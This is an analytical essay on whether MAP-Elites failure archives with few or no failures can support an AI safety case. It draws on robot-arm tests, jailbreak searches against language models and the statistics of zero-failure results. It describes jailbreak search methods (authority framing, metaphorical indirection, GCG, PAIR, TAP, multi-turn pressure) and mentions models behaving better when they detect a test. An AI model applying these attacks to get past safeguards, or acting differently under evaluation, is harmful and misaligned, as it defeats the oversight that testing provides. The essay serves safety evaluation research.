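# Whether a failure archive with few or no failures can support a claim that an agent is safe

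## What are a failure archive and a safety case?

A failure archive is a grid of test results for an agent, which is any system that acts with some independence, such as a robot arm, a driving program or a software assistant. Each box covers one type of situation and holds the worst behaviour that an automated search could provoke there. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plants and railways have long needed safety cases, and AI developers have taken an interest in them. A developer who runs such a search and finds few or no failures may offer the grid as evidence that the agent is safe. However, researchers designed the grid to find failures, which affects what anyone can conclude from its empty boxes.

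The underlying method is quality-diversity search, which returns many good solutions that differ in ways the user has chosen, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the best one. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) compares it with natural evolution, in which a species faces its hardest competition within its own niche. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, with design in mind. One of its examples is a search for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. The same method can test an agent if the solutions are test scenarios and the best scenario is the one in which the agent does worst.

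### How the search fills the grid

For testing, MAP-Elites runs like this:

1. Choose a score for how badly the agent did, and a few descriptors, which are measured features of a scenario or of the behaviour in it (the distance between two objects, say).
2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. The intervals cross to form a grid of cells.
3. Generate some scenarios at random, run the agent in each, and put each scenario into the cell that matches its descriptor values. Where several land in one cell, keep the worst case.
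4. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its scenario and change the copy slightly.
5. Run the agent in the changed scenario and find its cell. If the cell is empty, or its occupant was a milder case, the newcomer takes the place. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the search budget, the number of tests allowed, runs out.

The scenario that holds a cell is the cell's elite. Most of the method's ability to reach different cells comes from making small changes to elites. A changed copy often lands in a cell near its parent's, so the search can move gradually into parts of the grid that random sampling would almost never reach. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks. Most elites had parents in the same region of the grid, but the full ancestry of four randomly chosen elites passed through many regions. This suggests that elites in one part of the grid provide starting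 points for searching another.

The search cannot aim at a particular cell, because a scenario's descriptor values can be measured only after the scenario is built, and often only after the agent has run in it. Many scenarios, perhaps infinitely many, can share a cell, and the archive keeps one of them. Some cells will stay empty. According to Mouret and Clune, either no scenario with those descriptor values exists or the search failed to produce one, and the finished grid looks the same in both cases.

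Two numbers commonly sum up an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold any scenario, whether or not the agent failed in it. Authors differ on the denominator, since Mouret and Clune count only cells that it is possible to fill, while other studies divide by all cells. The QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley use as their main measure, adds up the scores of the elites:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

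Here *t* is the number of cells and *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the best score found in cell *i*, with zero for an empty cell. The total rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a more extreme case in a filled one.

High coverage does not guarantee a high QD-score. Pugh, Soros and Stanley ran MAP-Elites 20 times on a maze task, using a grid of 1,024 cells. Three runs filled every cell but scored about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000 points, because many cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end. The equivalent in testing would be a full grid of mild cases, with worse ones undiscovered in the same cells.

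### A robot arm, two bottles and a simulated user

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*, used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that helps a person grasp objects. In shared autonomy, the person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and moves towards it by itself. They tested hindsight optimization, a published and widely used program, partly because it had worked robustly for them in many settings.

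In the two-bottle experiment, nine numbers define a scenario. Four set the positions of the bottles within a 25 by 20 centimetre area of the table. The simulated user moves toward the wanted bottle in a straight line through five intermediate waypoints, and the other five numbers each shift one waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The archive's two descriptors are the distance between the bottles, divided into 25 intervals, and the user's variation from the straight path (the square root of the summed squares of the five displacements), divided into 100, which gives 2,500 cells. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the wanted bottle, capped at 10 seconds, and a scenario that reaches the cap is a failure.

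Each search had a budget of 10,000 scenarios. MAP-Elites drew the first 100 at random and generated the rest from elites. For comparison, Fontaine and Nikolaidis gave the same budget to plain random sampling and to CMA-ES, a strong general-purpose optimiser that searches for a single worst case. The table shows averages over five runs of each method. The last column is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

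| Search | Coverage | QD-score | Mean time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |

CMA-ES found slow scenarios but covered only a small part of the grid. Random sampling covered more but missed the edges, because randomly placed bottles tend to be a moderate distance apart. MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score but left 37% of the cells empty. Some of those cells were impossible to fill, since two bottles cannot stand closer together than their own width, but the coverage figure does not separate them from cells that the search missed.

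Much of the resulting map was unsurprising. The arm did the job quickly when the bottles were far apart and the user was steady, and it sometimes went for the wrong bottle when the user was erratic. But the arm also failed at the edge of the map where the user was nearly perfect. If one bottle stood close behind the other, the arm approached the front one on its way to the back one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed these elites and traced the failures to the program's cost function, which falls as the hand nears an object. Near the front bottle, the program therefore assigned almost all its probability to that bottle. When they removed the falling part of the cost, the arm reached the right bottle, both in this scenario and in one with an erratic user.

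The simulated user also contributed to the failure. It pushes more gently as the arm nears the next waypoint, and near the wrong bottle its push was too weak to overcome the robot's. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that a real person who pushed the joystick to its limit would get free, but only by fighting the robot. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a physical arm with real joystick input. So the fault exists outside the simulator, but its severity depends on how the person responds.

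Their claims for the method were fairly modest. They wanted to answer questions such as how noisy a user can be before the program breaks, rather than find the single worst case (a user who steadily pushes the wrong way, for instance), which they thought easy to find and unlikely in practice. They concluded that MAP-Elites finds a more diverse and more severe set of scenarios than the two alternatives. They said such sets can help engineers understand and tune a system and plan studies with real people, which they still called essential. They gave no failure rate for the arm and did not call it safe. They left the realism of scenes and simulated users for later work, and they said that choosing good descriptors remained a challenge. Their own descriptors did not include the alignment of the bottles, which turned out to matter a great deal.

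Later work has used the method for the same purpose. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, a review of his group's work, presents it as a way to discover rare, unanticipated failures. He also reports using the failures from the joystick task to redesign the arm's cost function. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists Meta's use of MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts, or inputs that provoke bad output, for its language model Llama 3. In all this work, testers hope to find failures because engineers can examine them and repair the causes.

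### The four parts of a safety case

Someone deciding whether to approve the system needs to know about the failures that remain. Safety cases grew out of that need. After a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that making developers follow fixed design rules did not make them think through whether the whole system was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems and divides each one into four parts.

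The objective states what must hold for the system to be safe enough. In their sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims and explains why the evidence is enough to support them. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, expert judgements, formal proofs and records of procedures. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including the version of the system, who can use it and how, and how long the case remains valid.

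A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to overturn it. Its objective must also concern an outcome. Buhl and colleagues do not accept as an objective that a developer tested the system with the best available techniques, because that is a fact about process. Running ten thousand scenarios through MAP-Elites without a failure would also be a fact about process. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to write well or review properly, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners think they do.

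Evidence supports a claim only through a warrant, the reason the evidence bears on the claim. Suppose an engineer claims that a crane hook will hold two tonnes because it held three tonnes on a test rig. The warrant is that steel that carries a heavy load without bending will also carry a lighter one, so a single test covers every load up to three tonnes. Someone may object that a thousand lifts can open a crack that one lift does not. This objection is a defeater, a specific doubt that breaks the step from evidence to claim if nobody answers it. The engineer could answer it with a fatigue test, or she could limit the claim to a few hundred lifts and retire the hook after that.

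### From the failures found to the failures not found

In a further experiment with the robot arm, Fontaine and Nikolaidis put an obstacle between the robot and a single bottle and made collision itself a descriptor. Half of the grid could then hold only scenarios in which the arm hit the obstacle. They ran 20,000 scenarios on each of two programs. For a rival program that blends the robot's commands with the human's at fixed weights, the collision half filled up. For hindsight optimization it stayed nearly empty, and they put the few collisions in it down to lags in the simulator. (In the other half the arm sometimes dithered in front of the obstacle until time ran out.)

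Suppose a developer claims that this arm will not hit things in a user's kitchen, and cites the nearly empty half of the grid as evidence. The warrant is much harder to state than it was for the hook. A hook that holds three tonnes will also hold two, but the arm's scenarios have no such order of severity. An arm that avoids the obstacle in one arrangement might strike it in another that differs by a centimetre and belongs to the same cell. The developer needs some other reason to think that the scenarios tried represent the ones not tried. That reason might come from how the search worked, how closely the simulator resembles the kitchen, or how the program is designed.

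Fontaine and Nikolaidis relied on the design of hindsight optimization, which treats the joystick only as a clue to what the person wants. The robot's own policy determines the motion, so an erratic hand does not steer the arm into the obstacle. Nikolaidis reasons similarly about a later archive for the joystick task, which has no time-outs once the objects are more than a certain distance apart. Beyond that distance, he writes, the robot can infer the goal correctly however noisy the input. He needs this explanation to get from the finite number of runs in the search to a claim about every input a user could give. A clean archive, one in which few or no cells hold a failure, contains only scenarios that the search tried. A safety claim also covers the scenarios it did not try, including those in cells that already look safe.

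## What does an archive with no failures show?

A claim that an agent never fails in a certain way is easy to refute and very hard to prove by testing. If a tester makes the robot arm hit an obstacle and can reproduce the collision, so that it can't be blamed on a simulator glitch, the claim is false, however many other runs went well. But after ten thousand runs without a collision, the next scenario may still end in one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry for cars, aircraft and robots. It defines a safety property as a statement that a certain bad event will not occur, and one concrete counterexample is enough to show that the system violates it. Testers who can only run the system, without reasoning about its internals, may need a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number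 of samples to prove that no counterexample exists. Formal verification, which works from a mathematical model of the system, can rule out failures, but large neural networks are generally too big for it.

Passed tests are still some evidence that an agent is safe. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows with further sampling, and statistics can quantify that growth. But counting the passes in an archive requires knowing which cells contain passes.

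### Four reasons for a missing failure

A part of the map without failures may reflect any of these situations:

- The search tried scenarios there and the agent passed them all.
- Such scenarios exist, but the search never produced one.
- No such scenario can exist, as with two bottles closer together than their own width.
- The situation has no cell, because the search could not generate it. The two-bottle experiment had no scenario with a third bottle, or with a child's hand on the table.

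Only the passed cells give evidence about how the agent behaves. Impossible cells are harmless, and a developer could fairly leave them out of the total if she could tell them apart from unreached cells. Situations without a cell do not appear in the grid.

Some published maps also don't show which cells the model passed and which the search never reached. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used MAP-Elites to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Dark areas of the resulting heat map mark combinations that the search never explored or that the model consistently refused. A log of how many prompts landed in each cell would distinguish the two cases.

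### A clean archive for GPT-5-Mini

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, obtained a clean archive for a commercial language model. They ran MAP-Elites on Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini. Both descriptors measure the prompt. Query indirection runs from a plain request (0) to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one (1), and authority framing runs from no claimed authority (0) to the persona of an administrator or expert (1). Each axis has 25 intervals, so the grid has 625 cells.

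The search started from 100 prompts covering ten categories of harm, including violence, malware, fraud and self-harm, and used 15,000 queries on each model. Half of the mutations shifted a prompt along one of the two axes. The others paraphrased it, swapped its nouns, added a hostile string of text or blended it with another prompt. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every reply in all ten categories. Munshi and colleagues call the highest of a reply's ten category scores its Alignment Deviation, which ranges from 0 to 1. A cell fails if its elite scores above 0.5.

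| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 63.04% (394 cells) | 36.32% (227 cells) | 72.32% (452 cells) |
| Failing cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

Munshi and colleagues call the GPT-5-Mini result "the ideal outcome from a safety perspective" and describe the model as uniformly safe across a well-covered space. They suggest that the limit at 0.50 comes from a qualitatively stronger alignment mechanism than the other two models have. (They also write that GPT-5-Mini had the lowest QD-score of the three, although their own figures give GPT-OSS-20B a lower one.)

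The search used an average of 33 queries on each of the 452 filled cells, though it will not have spread them evenly. Some of the 173 empty cells may have been impossible to fill because of how GPT-5-Mini assigned prompts to cells. It scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on each axis, and language models tend to choose round numbers for such scores. If GPT-5-Mini had used only multiples of 0.05, its 21 possible values would have fallen into 21 of the 25 intervals on each axis, and at most 441 cells could have filled. The search filled slightly more than that, so some scores were not multiples of 0.05. But if most were, the search came close to filling every cell it could, and the coverage figure understates how thorough it was.

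Some empty cells may also be passes. The search settings include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If the search treated a cell as empty whenever its best score fell below that value, the cells with the firmest refusals would look unexplored. The maps do not help much, since one uses white for safe cells and another uses white for unexplored ones.

Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B, each of which filtered or rewrote prompts before they reached the model. With a "constitutional" rewriter, coverage fell from 63.0% to 18.7%, and the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107. But 91.5% of the cells that the search did fill still failed, compared with 93.9% without the defence. The map does not show whether the unfilled cells had become safe or only harder for the search to reach.

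### Why every search stopped at 0.50

Munshi and colleagues gave the same budget of 15,000 queries to four other searches: random sampling, GCG, PAIR and TAP. GCG adds a string of text to the prompt and tunes it with the model's gradients. It needs access to the model's internals, so it could not run on GPT-5-Mini. PAIR has an attacking language model refine a prompt repeatedly, and TAP does so along a branching tree of attempts.

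| Search | GPT-OSS-20B: coverage | Failing cells | Highest score | GPT-5-Mini: coverage | Failing cells | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.80% | 3 | 0.97 | 9.01% | 0 | 0.50 |
| GCG | 34.72% | 0 | 0.50 | not run | not run | not run |
| TAP | 25.60% | 68 | 1.00 | 30.08% | 0 | 0.50 |
| PAIR | 63.20% | 73 | 1.00 | 58.56% | 0 | 0.50 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.32% | 146 | 1.00 | 72.32% | 0 | 0.50 |

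GCG also produced a clean archive on GPT-OSS-20B, filling 217 cells with no failures and a highest score of 0.50. A developer who had run only GCG could have called the model uniformly safe, but MAP-Elites found 146 failing cells in it, and random sampling found three failing cells among the five it filled. The GCG figures may not be fully reliable, because those for Llama-3-8B include 173 failing cells and a coverage of 7.20%, which is only 45 cells. However, TAP and PAIR also missed many failures, each finding about half as many failing cells as MAP-Elites.

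On GPT-5-Mini, all four searches reached the same top score, 0.50. Random sampling filled less than a tenth of the grid, and MAP-Elites filled eight times as much without scoring higher. If the score tracked how far the worst reply strayed from safe behaviour, a better search should have found a reply at least slightly worse. The scoring rule may explain why MAP-Elites did not.

Each judge gave both a verdict (safe or unsafe) and a confidence score, and the settings list an equal weighting of the vote and the mean probability. The natural reading is that a reply's score in each category was

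$$s = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,p$$

where *v* is the share of judges who voted "unsafe" and *p* is the mean of their confidence scores. If both judges vote "safe", *v* is 0 and *s* cannot exceed 0.5, whatever *p* is. A score above 0.5 then requires at least one vote of "unsafe". On this reading the ceiling is a property of the formula, which would also explain why GCG ran into the same one on a much weaker model.

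A reply could score close to 0.50 in two ways. The confidence score may express how sure a judge was of its own verdict, in which case a refusal that both judges confidently passed would score almost 0.5. That would fit the average of 0.47 for a model that Munshi and colleagues say consistently refused. Alternatively, *p* may be the probability of harm, and the judges may have disagreed. If one was certain that a reply was harmful and the other was certain that it was harmless, *v*, *p* and *s* would all be 0.5. The reply would then count as safe, because only scores above 0.5 are failures.

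If confident refusals produced the ceiling, the count of zero failing cells is as reliable as the judges, but if split verdicts produced it, some of the "safe" cells contain replies that one of the two judges considered unsafe. Munshi and colleagues released their framework but not the elite prompts, which attackers could use, so an outsider would have to inspect the code or repeat the search to find out which explanation is correct.

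The choice between "above 0.5" and "at least 0.5" also matters. Unless 0.50 is a rounded figure, the second rule would give GPT-5-Mini at least one failing cell and possibly many. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of misaligned AI, reports that one model's rate of misaligned replies was either 26.87% or 42.00%, depending only on whether the threshold included the boundary score.

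A flat score also weakens the search. If a reply that almost breaks the rules scores the same as a firm refusal, the scores can't guide MAP-Elites toward a failure. Mitra met this problem with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mitra scored a refusal 0, an ambiguous reply 0.4 and compliance 0.8 or more, and every attack strategy against Claude peaked at 0.4. This was a second clean archive, though much sparser, with 36 of 216 cells filled after 30 generations of 30 prompts. Mitra attributes the plateau to the lack of any signal for the search to follow, suspects that it depends on the search budget, and explicitly does not claim that Claude is unattackable.

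Munshi and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the score and the search method. When a standard toxicity classifier guided MAP-Elites instead, the failing cells fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. They explain that such classifiers miss harmful content in a neutral or technical tone, such as misinformation or hacking instructions. When they kept their score but replaced MAP-Elites with random sampling, the counts fell to 30 and 3. GPT-5-Mini still had no failing cells in either test. That counts in its favour, although both tests seem to use the same judges for the final count and so have the same ceiling.

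### Who wrote the attacks

GPT-5-Mini was the target of the search, the scorer that placed prompts on the grid, and the model that wrote the mutated prompts. A model with safety training may not write strong attacks, or may write the kind it was trained to refuse. Its prompts did break the other two models in hundreds of cells, but an attacker from a different developer would have been a better test of GPT-5-Mini. If PAIR and TAP used the same model as their attacker, the searches are less independent than they appear, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

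The testers also limited replies to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning models in this family, including the mini version available to developers through the API, can reason at length before they answer. If that reasoning counted toward the limit, some replies would have ended before any answer appeared, and the judges would have found nothing harmful in them.

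### Seven models that did fail

The best evidence for GPT-5-Mini's safety is that the same search found failures in every other model tested. Munshi and colleagues ran the search on Llama-3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and five more models, with only 3,000 queries for each of the five. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Coverage | Failing cells | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.9% | 146 | 0.993 |
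| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 128 | 0.987 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 95 | 0.973 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2% | 85 | 0.980 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.6% | 71 | 0.982 |

These searches used a fifth of the queries and covered far less of the grid than the one on GPT-5-Mini, but they still found at least 71 failing cells per model. The method could therefore find failures in well-defended commercial models, so finding none in GPT-5-Mini is some evidence that it resisted single prompts from this search better than seven other models did. That is useful to someone choosing between models, and Munshi and colleagues also recommend such maps for comparing versions of the same model.

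The pooled map of the five models also leaves 136 of its 625 cells unaccounted for. At least one model failed in 193 cells, and Munshi and colleagues count 296 in which none did. Perhaps no search reached the rest.

Larger tests of newer models have also found failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 distinct harmful requests, whereas Munshi and colleagues started from 100 prompts. Five judge models from different vendors checked each apparently successful attack, and a reply counted only if at least four of them confirmed it as harmful. All three models resisted most attacks, but they gave 1,315, 620 and 1,282 confirmed harmful replies. A model with no failures at all would therefore be a remarkable exception, and it makes sense to suspect the test before accepting the result.

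### What other testers found in GPT-5-Mini

Munshi and colleagues list four limitations that concern the maps. Two descriptors cannot capture everything about how a model fails, the two judges may have biases that humans should check, and 15,000 queries may be too few for the models with lower coverage. The fourth is that every test consisted of a single prompt and a single reply. The grid therefore has no cell for a conversation in which the user returns to the request several times. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) describes attacks that ran for up to five rounds. The success rate rose with every round from the second to the fifth for nearly all models, and the rise was especially large for models that had looked robust early on.

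Other tests of GPT-5-Mini did find failures. The version that Munshi and colleagues attacked is dated 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI published the model's system card. In the card, OpenAI reports that the mini reasoning model responded safely to 93.6% of a set of difficult prompts, which experts with biosafety-related doctorates wrote to extract dangerous biological information, and to 96.8% of a second set, filtered to resemble risky real traffic. The model therefore failed on 6.4% and 3.2% of the prompts, before OpenAI's additional safeguards were applied. OpenAI chose these prompts for their difficulty, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use, and biological weapons are not one of the ten categories in the archive.

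In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether GPT-5-Mini, perhaps in a different release, obeys its instructions in the right order of priority. For instance, a system message might forbid it to reveal a PIN while the user tries to talk it into doing so. Human testers who adapted their attacks as they went got past GPT-5-Mini in 36.2% of cases. In a separate evaluation, with a safety policy in the system message, the model behaved unsafely 6.6% of the time. Extra training cut these rates to 11.8% and 0.7%. The first kind of failure lies outside the archive, because leaking a PIN is harmful only when an instruction forbids it, and Munshi and colleagues' prompts contained no such instruction. The 6.6% is harder to dismiss, because it concerns unsafe requests of the general sort that the archive was supposed to cover.

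One independent result is consistent with the clean archive. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one family of jailbreaks on ten OpenAI models, using five harmful queries for each. Six models, including GPT-5-Mini, resisted all five queries. GPT-5.1 gave way in only 4.2% of attempts, but those attempts covered three of the five queries. The paper concludes from the six models' lack of failures that their resistance is "absolute rather than statistical", but five queries are too few to support that. A model vulnerable to one harmful query in ten would still show no failures on five randomly chosen queries 59% of the time.

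## How much evidence do passed tests carry?

Six OpenAI models each resisted five harmful queries, and five was too few to call their resistance absolute. The number that would be enough depends on the failure rate that a developer wants to rule out, and the calculation is short. Suppose every test has the same chance *p* of failure and no test influences another. The chance that *n* tests all pass is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a clean run would take surprising luck, so a clean run is a reason to reject large values of *p*. Statisticians usually reject every value that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

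$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, if the series has more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for shorter series. Five queries without a failure give a limit of 45%, so any of the six models could have been vulnerable to nearly half of such queries. It takes 299 passes without a failure to lower the limit to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

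A tester who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, and 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies below it. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 300 passes, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%. They also warn that a cautious upper limit can backfire if someone uses it as the rate in a further calculation.

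### How low a rate can testing show?

The limit shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so demonstrating a very low rate takes a very large number of them. Buhl and colleagues sketched an objective for frontier AI in which the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays below one in ten million. Demonstrating that by this method would take about thirty million failure-free years of operation.

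Aviation engineers met the problem decades ago, because the usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect working shows about software with such a requirement. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, who has watched it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, they derived

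$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge. In one example, the tester needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. The tester essentially has to believe the program meets that target before the test begins.

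In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* based its case on how long testing takes. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A test that reliably distinguishes this system from one ten times more likely to fail has to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years. Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, in which a system receives one input a day, a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, and 1.3 years of testing is enough. They thought such systems too slow to count as real-time software, but the case is relevant to a software agent that handles few dangerous requests and runs cheaply on many machines.

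Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), objecting to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how many tests someone can pay for. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test harness and about whatever judges the output now mattered more.

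Testers also repair the faults they find, which makes passed tests harder to count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) follow a command and control system through 130 failures and repairs. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault could be. If a developer patches an agent after one archive and then produces an archive with no failures, the passes from before the patch do not simply carry over to the new version.

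### How far should a clean result move an opinion?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Let an unsafe system fail at a rate *p*<sub>u</sub> and a safe one at a lower rate *p*<sub>s</sub>. For *n* independent passes,

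$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

A ratio of 1 provides no evidence, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a tenth of what they were. Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, a run with no failures has a ratio of 0.77. A regulator who began with a 50% belief that the model was unsafe should lower it to about 44%.

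Kaur's table of required sample sizes assumes, as in this example, that the safe system fails half as often as the unsafe one. It gives these numbers of independent clean tests:

| Odds of "unsafe" fall to | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| One tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| One hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

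The appropriate row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a wrongly approved system 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the bottom row. AdvBench reaches the middle row for a harm with a 1% rate, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But if nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

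These ratios depend on what counts as safe. If the safe model never fails, the same 520 passes give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77. Kaur's claim that a clean run can outweigh a single observed failure also needs qualification. At a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times the evidence of a run with one failure, but both results favour the safe model, because it would fail two or three times in 520 prompts on average. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts gives a ratio of 1.54, which counts against the model.

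The formula also assumes that tests are independent, whereas an adaptive search chooses each test in the light of earlier ones. For adaptive testing Kaur replaces the failure rates with two properties of the whole procedure:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that a campaign of attacks finds a failure in an unsafe system, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that it finds one in a safe system, and *n* is the number of trials, where a trial is one complete campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A MAP-Elites run of 15,000 queries is also one trial, and a second would need a new random seed and an empty archive.

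A single clean campaign can still be strong evidence. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, it has a ratio of 0.11, which AdvBench-style testing at a 0.1% rate would need about 4,400 prompts to match. But if *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.85, even five clean campaigns have a ratio of only 0.13, because the attack succeeds against safe systems almost as often as against unsafe ones. When the two rates are equal, a clean campaign is no evidence at all. Kaur therefore considers attack success rate the wrong measure of a test, since it resembles *q*<sub>1</sub> alone and the evidence depends on the gap between *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub>.

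Kaur's values are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. Measuring *q*<sub>1</sub> requires a reference system with a known fault, and even then the value will be too high if the system under test behaves better when it detects a test. Measuring *q*<sub>0</sub> requires a system that everyone agrees is safe enough. The search that found nothing in GPT-5-Mini found failures in all seven other models, which suggests a high *q*<sub>1</sub>. Nobody has measured how often it would also find a failing cell in an acceptably safe model, so the clean archive's likelihood ratio can't be calculated.

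### 15,000 clean tests in 625 cells

Consider a grid of 625 cells and a budget of 15,000 tests, as in the GPT-5-Mini experiment, and suppose that every cell received exactly 24 tests and the agent passed them all. If the tests were independent draws from the use distribution, meaning that each situation came up as often as it does in real use, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be

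$$1 - 0.05^{1/15000} \approx 0.02\%$$

or one failure in 5,000 uses. An agent that failed once in 10,000 uses would still pass all 15,000 tests 22% of the time.

A failure archive is supposed to support a more detailed claim, that the agent is safe in each type of situation. For one cell the evidence is 24 passes, and if those are independent draws from that cell, the limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 11.7\%$$

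Each of these limits has a 5% chance of being too low, and with 625 limits, some probably are. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the developer must cut each cell's chance of error to about 0.008%, which raises the limit to 1 − 0.000082<sup>1/24</sup>, or about 32%. So 15,000 clean tests would not rule out an agent that fails almost a third of the time in some type of situation.

The true failure rates cannot all be close to their cell limits, because an agent that failed 11.7% of the time everywhere would have practically no chance of passing 15,000 straight tests. Averaging the cell limits would therefore overstate the overall risk by a factor of almost 600. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three more generally because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several limits. The cell limits are the right ones when the claim concerns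 every cell, for example because an attacker could choose the worst one.

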